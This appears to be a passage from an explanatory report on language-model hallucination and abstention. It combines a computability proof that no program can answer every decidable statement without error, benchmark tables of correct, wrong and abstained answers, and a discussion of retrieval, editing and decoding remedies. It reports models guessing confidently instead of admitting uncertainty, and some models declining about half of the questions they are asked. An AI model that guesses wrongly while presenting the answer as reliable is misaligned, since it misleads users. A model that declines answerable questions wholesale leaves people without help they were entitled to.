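The questions are about statements in a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. The theory must be free of contradictions and strong enough for arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Some statements are provable in the theory. Others are refutable, which means that the theory proves their negation. The rest are undecided. Ideally, a system would answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and abstain on the undecided ones. No program can do this, for the following reason:

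1. Suppose that such a program exists, and let $S$ be the set of statements to which it answers "yes".
2. $S$ contains every provable statement and no refutable one, so it separates the two groups.
3. Another program can determine whether any given statement is in $S$ by running the first program and checking whether it answers "yes".
4. By a theorem that Imamura takes from a 1958 paper by the logician Raymond Smullyan, no program can do this for any set that separates the two groups. The supposed program therefore cannot exist.

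A self-referring statement shows why step 4 is true. Logicians can construct a statement $G$ in the theory that is equivalent to "the program does not answer 'yes' to $G$". The theory is strong enough to prove the result of any computation that finishes, so it can prove what the program answers:

- If the program answers "yes", the theory can prove that it did. This refutes $G$, so the answer is wrong.
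- If the program answers "no", the theory can prove that it did not answer "yes". This proves $G$, so the answer is wrong again.
- If the program abstains, the theory can also prove that it did not answer "yes". $G$ is then provable, and the program has left a provable statement unanswered.

A program that never errs must therefore abstain on $G$. Engineers could store the correct answer to $G$ in a table, but the program with the table would have its own version of $G$. So any program that never errs leaves infinitely many provable or refutable statements unanswered.

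A program with unlimited time could search all possible proofs until it proved or refuted a given statement. It would eventually answer every statement that can be proved or refuted, but would run forever on the rest. With a time limit, it would always finish, but it would abstain on some statements it could have answered with more time, because no program can calculate a limit that is always long enough.

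The theorem does not apply to a fixed list of product codes, or to theories for which a program can settle every statement, such as arithmetic with addition only or the algebra of real numbers. Like the diagonal proof, it also gives no rate. The unanswered statements could be as rare among users' questions as the long questions in the first example, so a system might never err and still answer nearly everything people ask.

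Whether abstention refutes the claim of Mohsin and colleagues depends on what "eliminate" means. If it means giving no false answers, a system can meet that standard by abstaining. If the system must also answer every question that has a provable answer, no program can meet it. Adding a finite store, new weights or a computable output rule does not change that.

### How often current models abstain and err

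Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages in the table are calculated from their rounded scores and may be off by a point or two.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
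| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61 | 9 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5 with check | 42 | 14 | 44 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| Grok 4 with check | 36 | 15 | 49 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34 | 20 | 46 | 37 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject it.

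Kalai and colleagues then used what they call an open rubric, stating the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by always abstaining. With a penalty of one point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

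These models ran with default settings, and GPT-5's accuracy of 49% suggests that it was not searching the web. With web search, GPT-5-thinking reached the 95.1% mentioned earlier, which leaves at most 5% for errors and abstentions together. Search therefore raised accuracy on these questions more than abstention could. OpenAI writes that models with nearly 100% accuracy eliminate hallucinations on such simple tests. But the strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested with search still had hallucination rates of 30% to 38% on harder questions with long answers. Models also abstain less in long answers than in short ones, so abstention rates from SimpleQA are a poor guide to how often a model will admit uncertainty in a report.

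Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they still guess. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which tests models without search. By September 2026, it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. Since the index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, about 24 of every 100 answers were wrong, and the model abstained or was only partly right on about nine. In April, Artificial Analysis had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which implies that about 37 of every 100 answers were wrong and about six were abstentions or only partly right. The newer model made fewer errors mainly by answering more questions correctly rather than by abstaining more often.

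MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September list, at 1%. Because this rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, the model must have declined almost every question it did not answer correctly. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate its confidence each time.

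Some larger models also decline often. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of questions, GPT-5 mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. *KGHaluBench* warns that so much abstention limits a model's usefulness, and recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define abstention differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* accepts only the exact reply "IDK". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also counts "I am not sure" and replies that point out a problem with the question.

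An abstention can contain falsehoods too. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, includes a manual check of 64 abstentions. In 23 of them, the model declined to answer the question but made specific claims about related subjects. In 11 of those 23, some of the claims were false or referred to things that don't exist.

### Which remedy shows when to abstain

To abstain at the right time, a system needs some sign that its answer is likely to be wrong. Of the three remedies, only retrieval provides one from outside the model. If the manufacturer's store covers every product and a search for the code "P-47" finds nothing, the system has a good reason to decline to answer.

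But a search that ranks passages by their vectors always returns the highest-scoring ones, even if none is relevant. It can return nothing only if the system also applies a minimum score or a filter. Even then, a relevant passage that lacks the answer can get through. The system therefore needs another model to judge whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question.

When evidence is clearly missing, simply instructing a model to abstain can work well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. With this instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. These rates are rough estimates because the test had so few questions.

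OpenAI points out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds no clear answer. Search results also may not reveal a mistake in counting or arithmetic.

Continual learning gives no comparable sign. After training on the P-40's warranty, a model has no list of the facts it has learned, and it can produce a warranty for the P-47 just as fluently. An editing method such as GRACE can detect that a question matches none of its stored corrections, but the original weights may still contain the answer. A consistency check can help, but it misses any falsehood the model repeats.

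Constrained decoding can permit "none of these", which gives the model a way to abstain but no information about when to do so. The amount of probability the mask removes is not a reliable sign that the model should abstain. In the diabetes example, the mask removed 65% of the probability at the first token, mostly from "The", which would have started a sentence.

A mask can, however, enforce a decision based on the search results. If the hospital's filtered search returns no policy for a patient, the software can block every answer except "ask a pharmacist", so the model cannot guess, however confident it is. If the search returns the wrong policy, the software will not block the answer, and the patient may still get the wrong drug.
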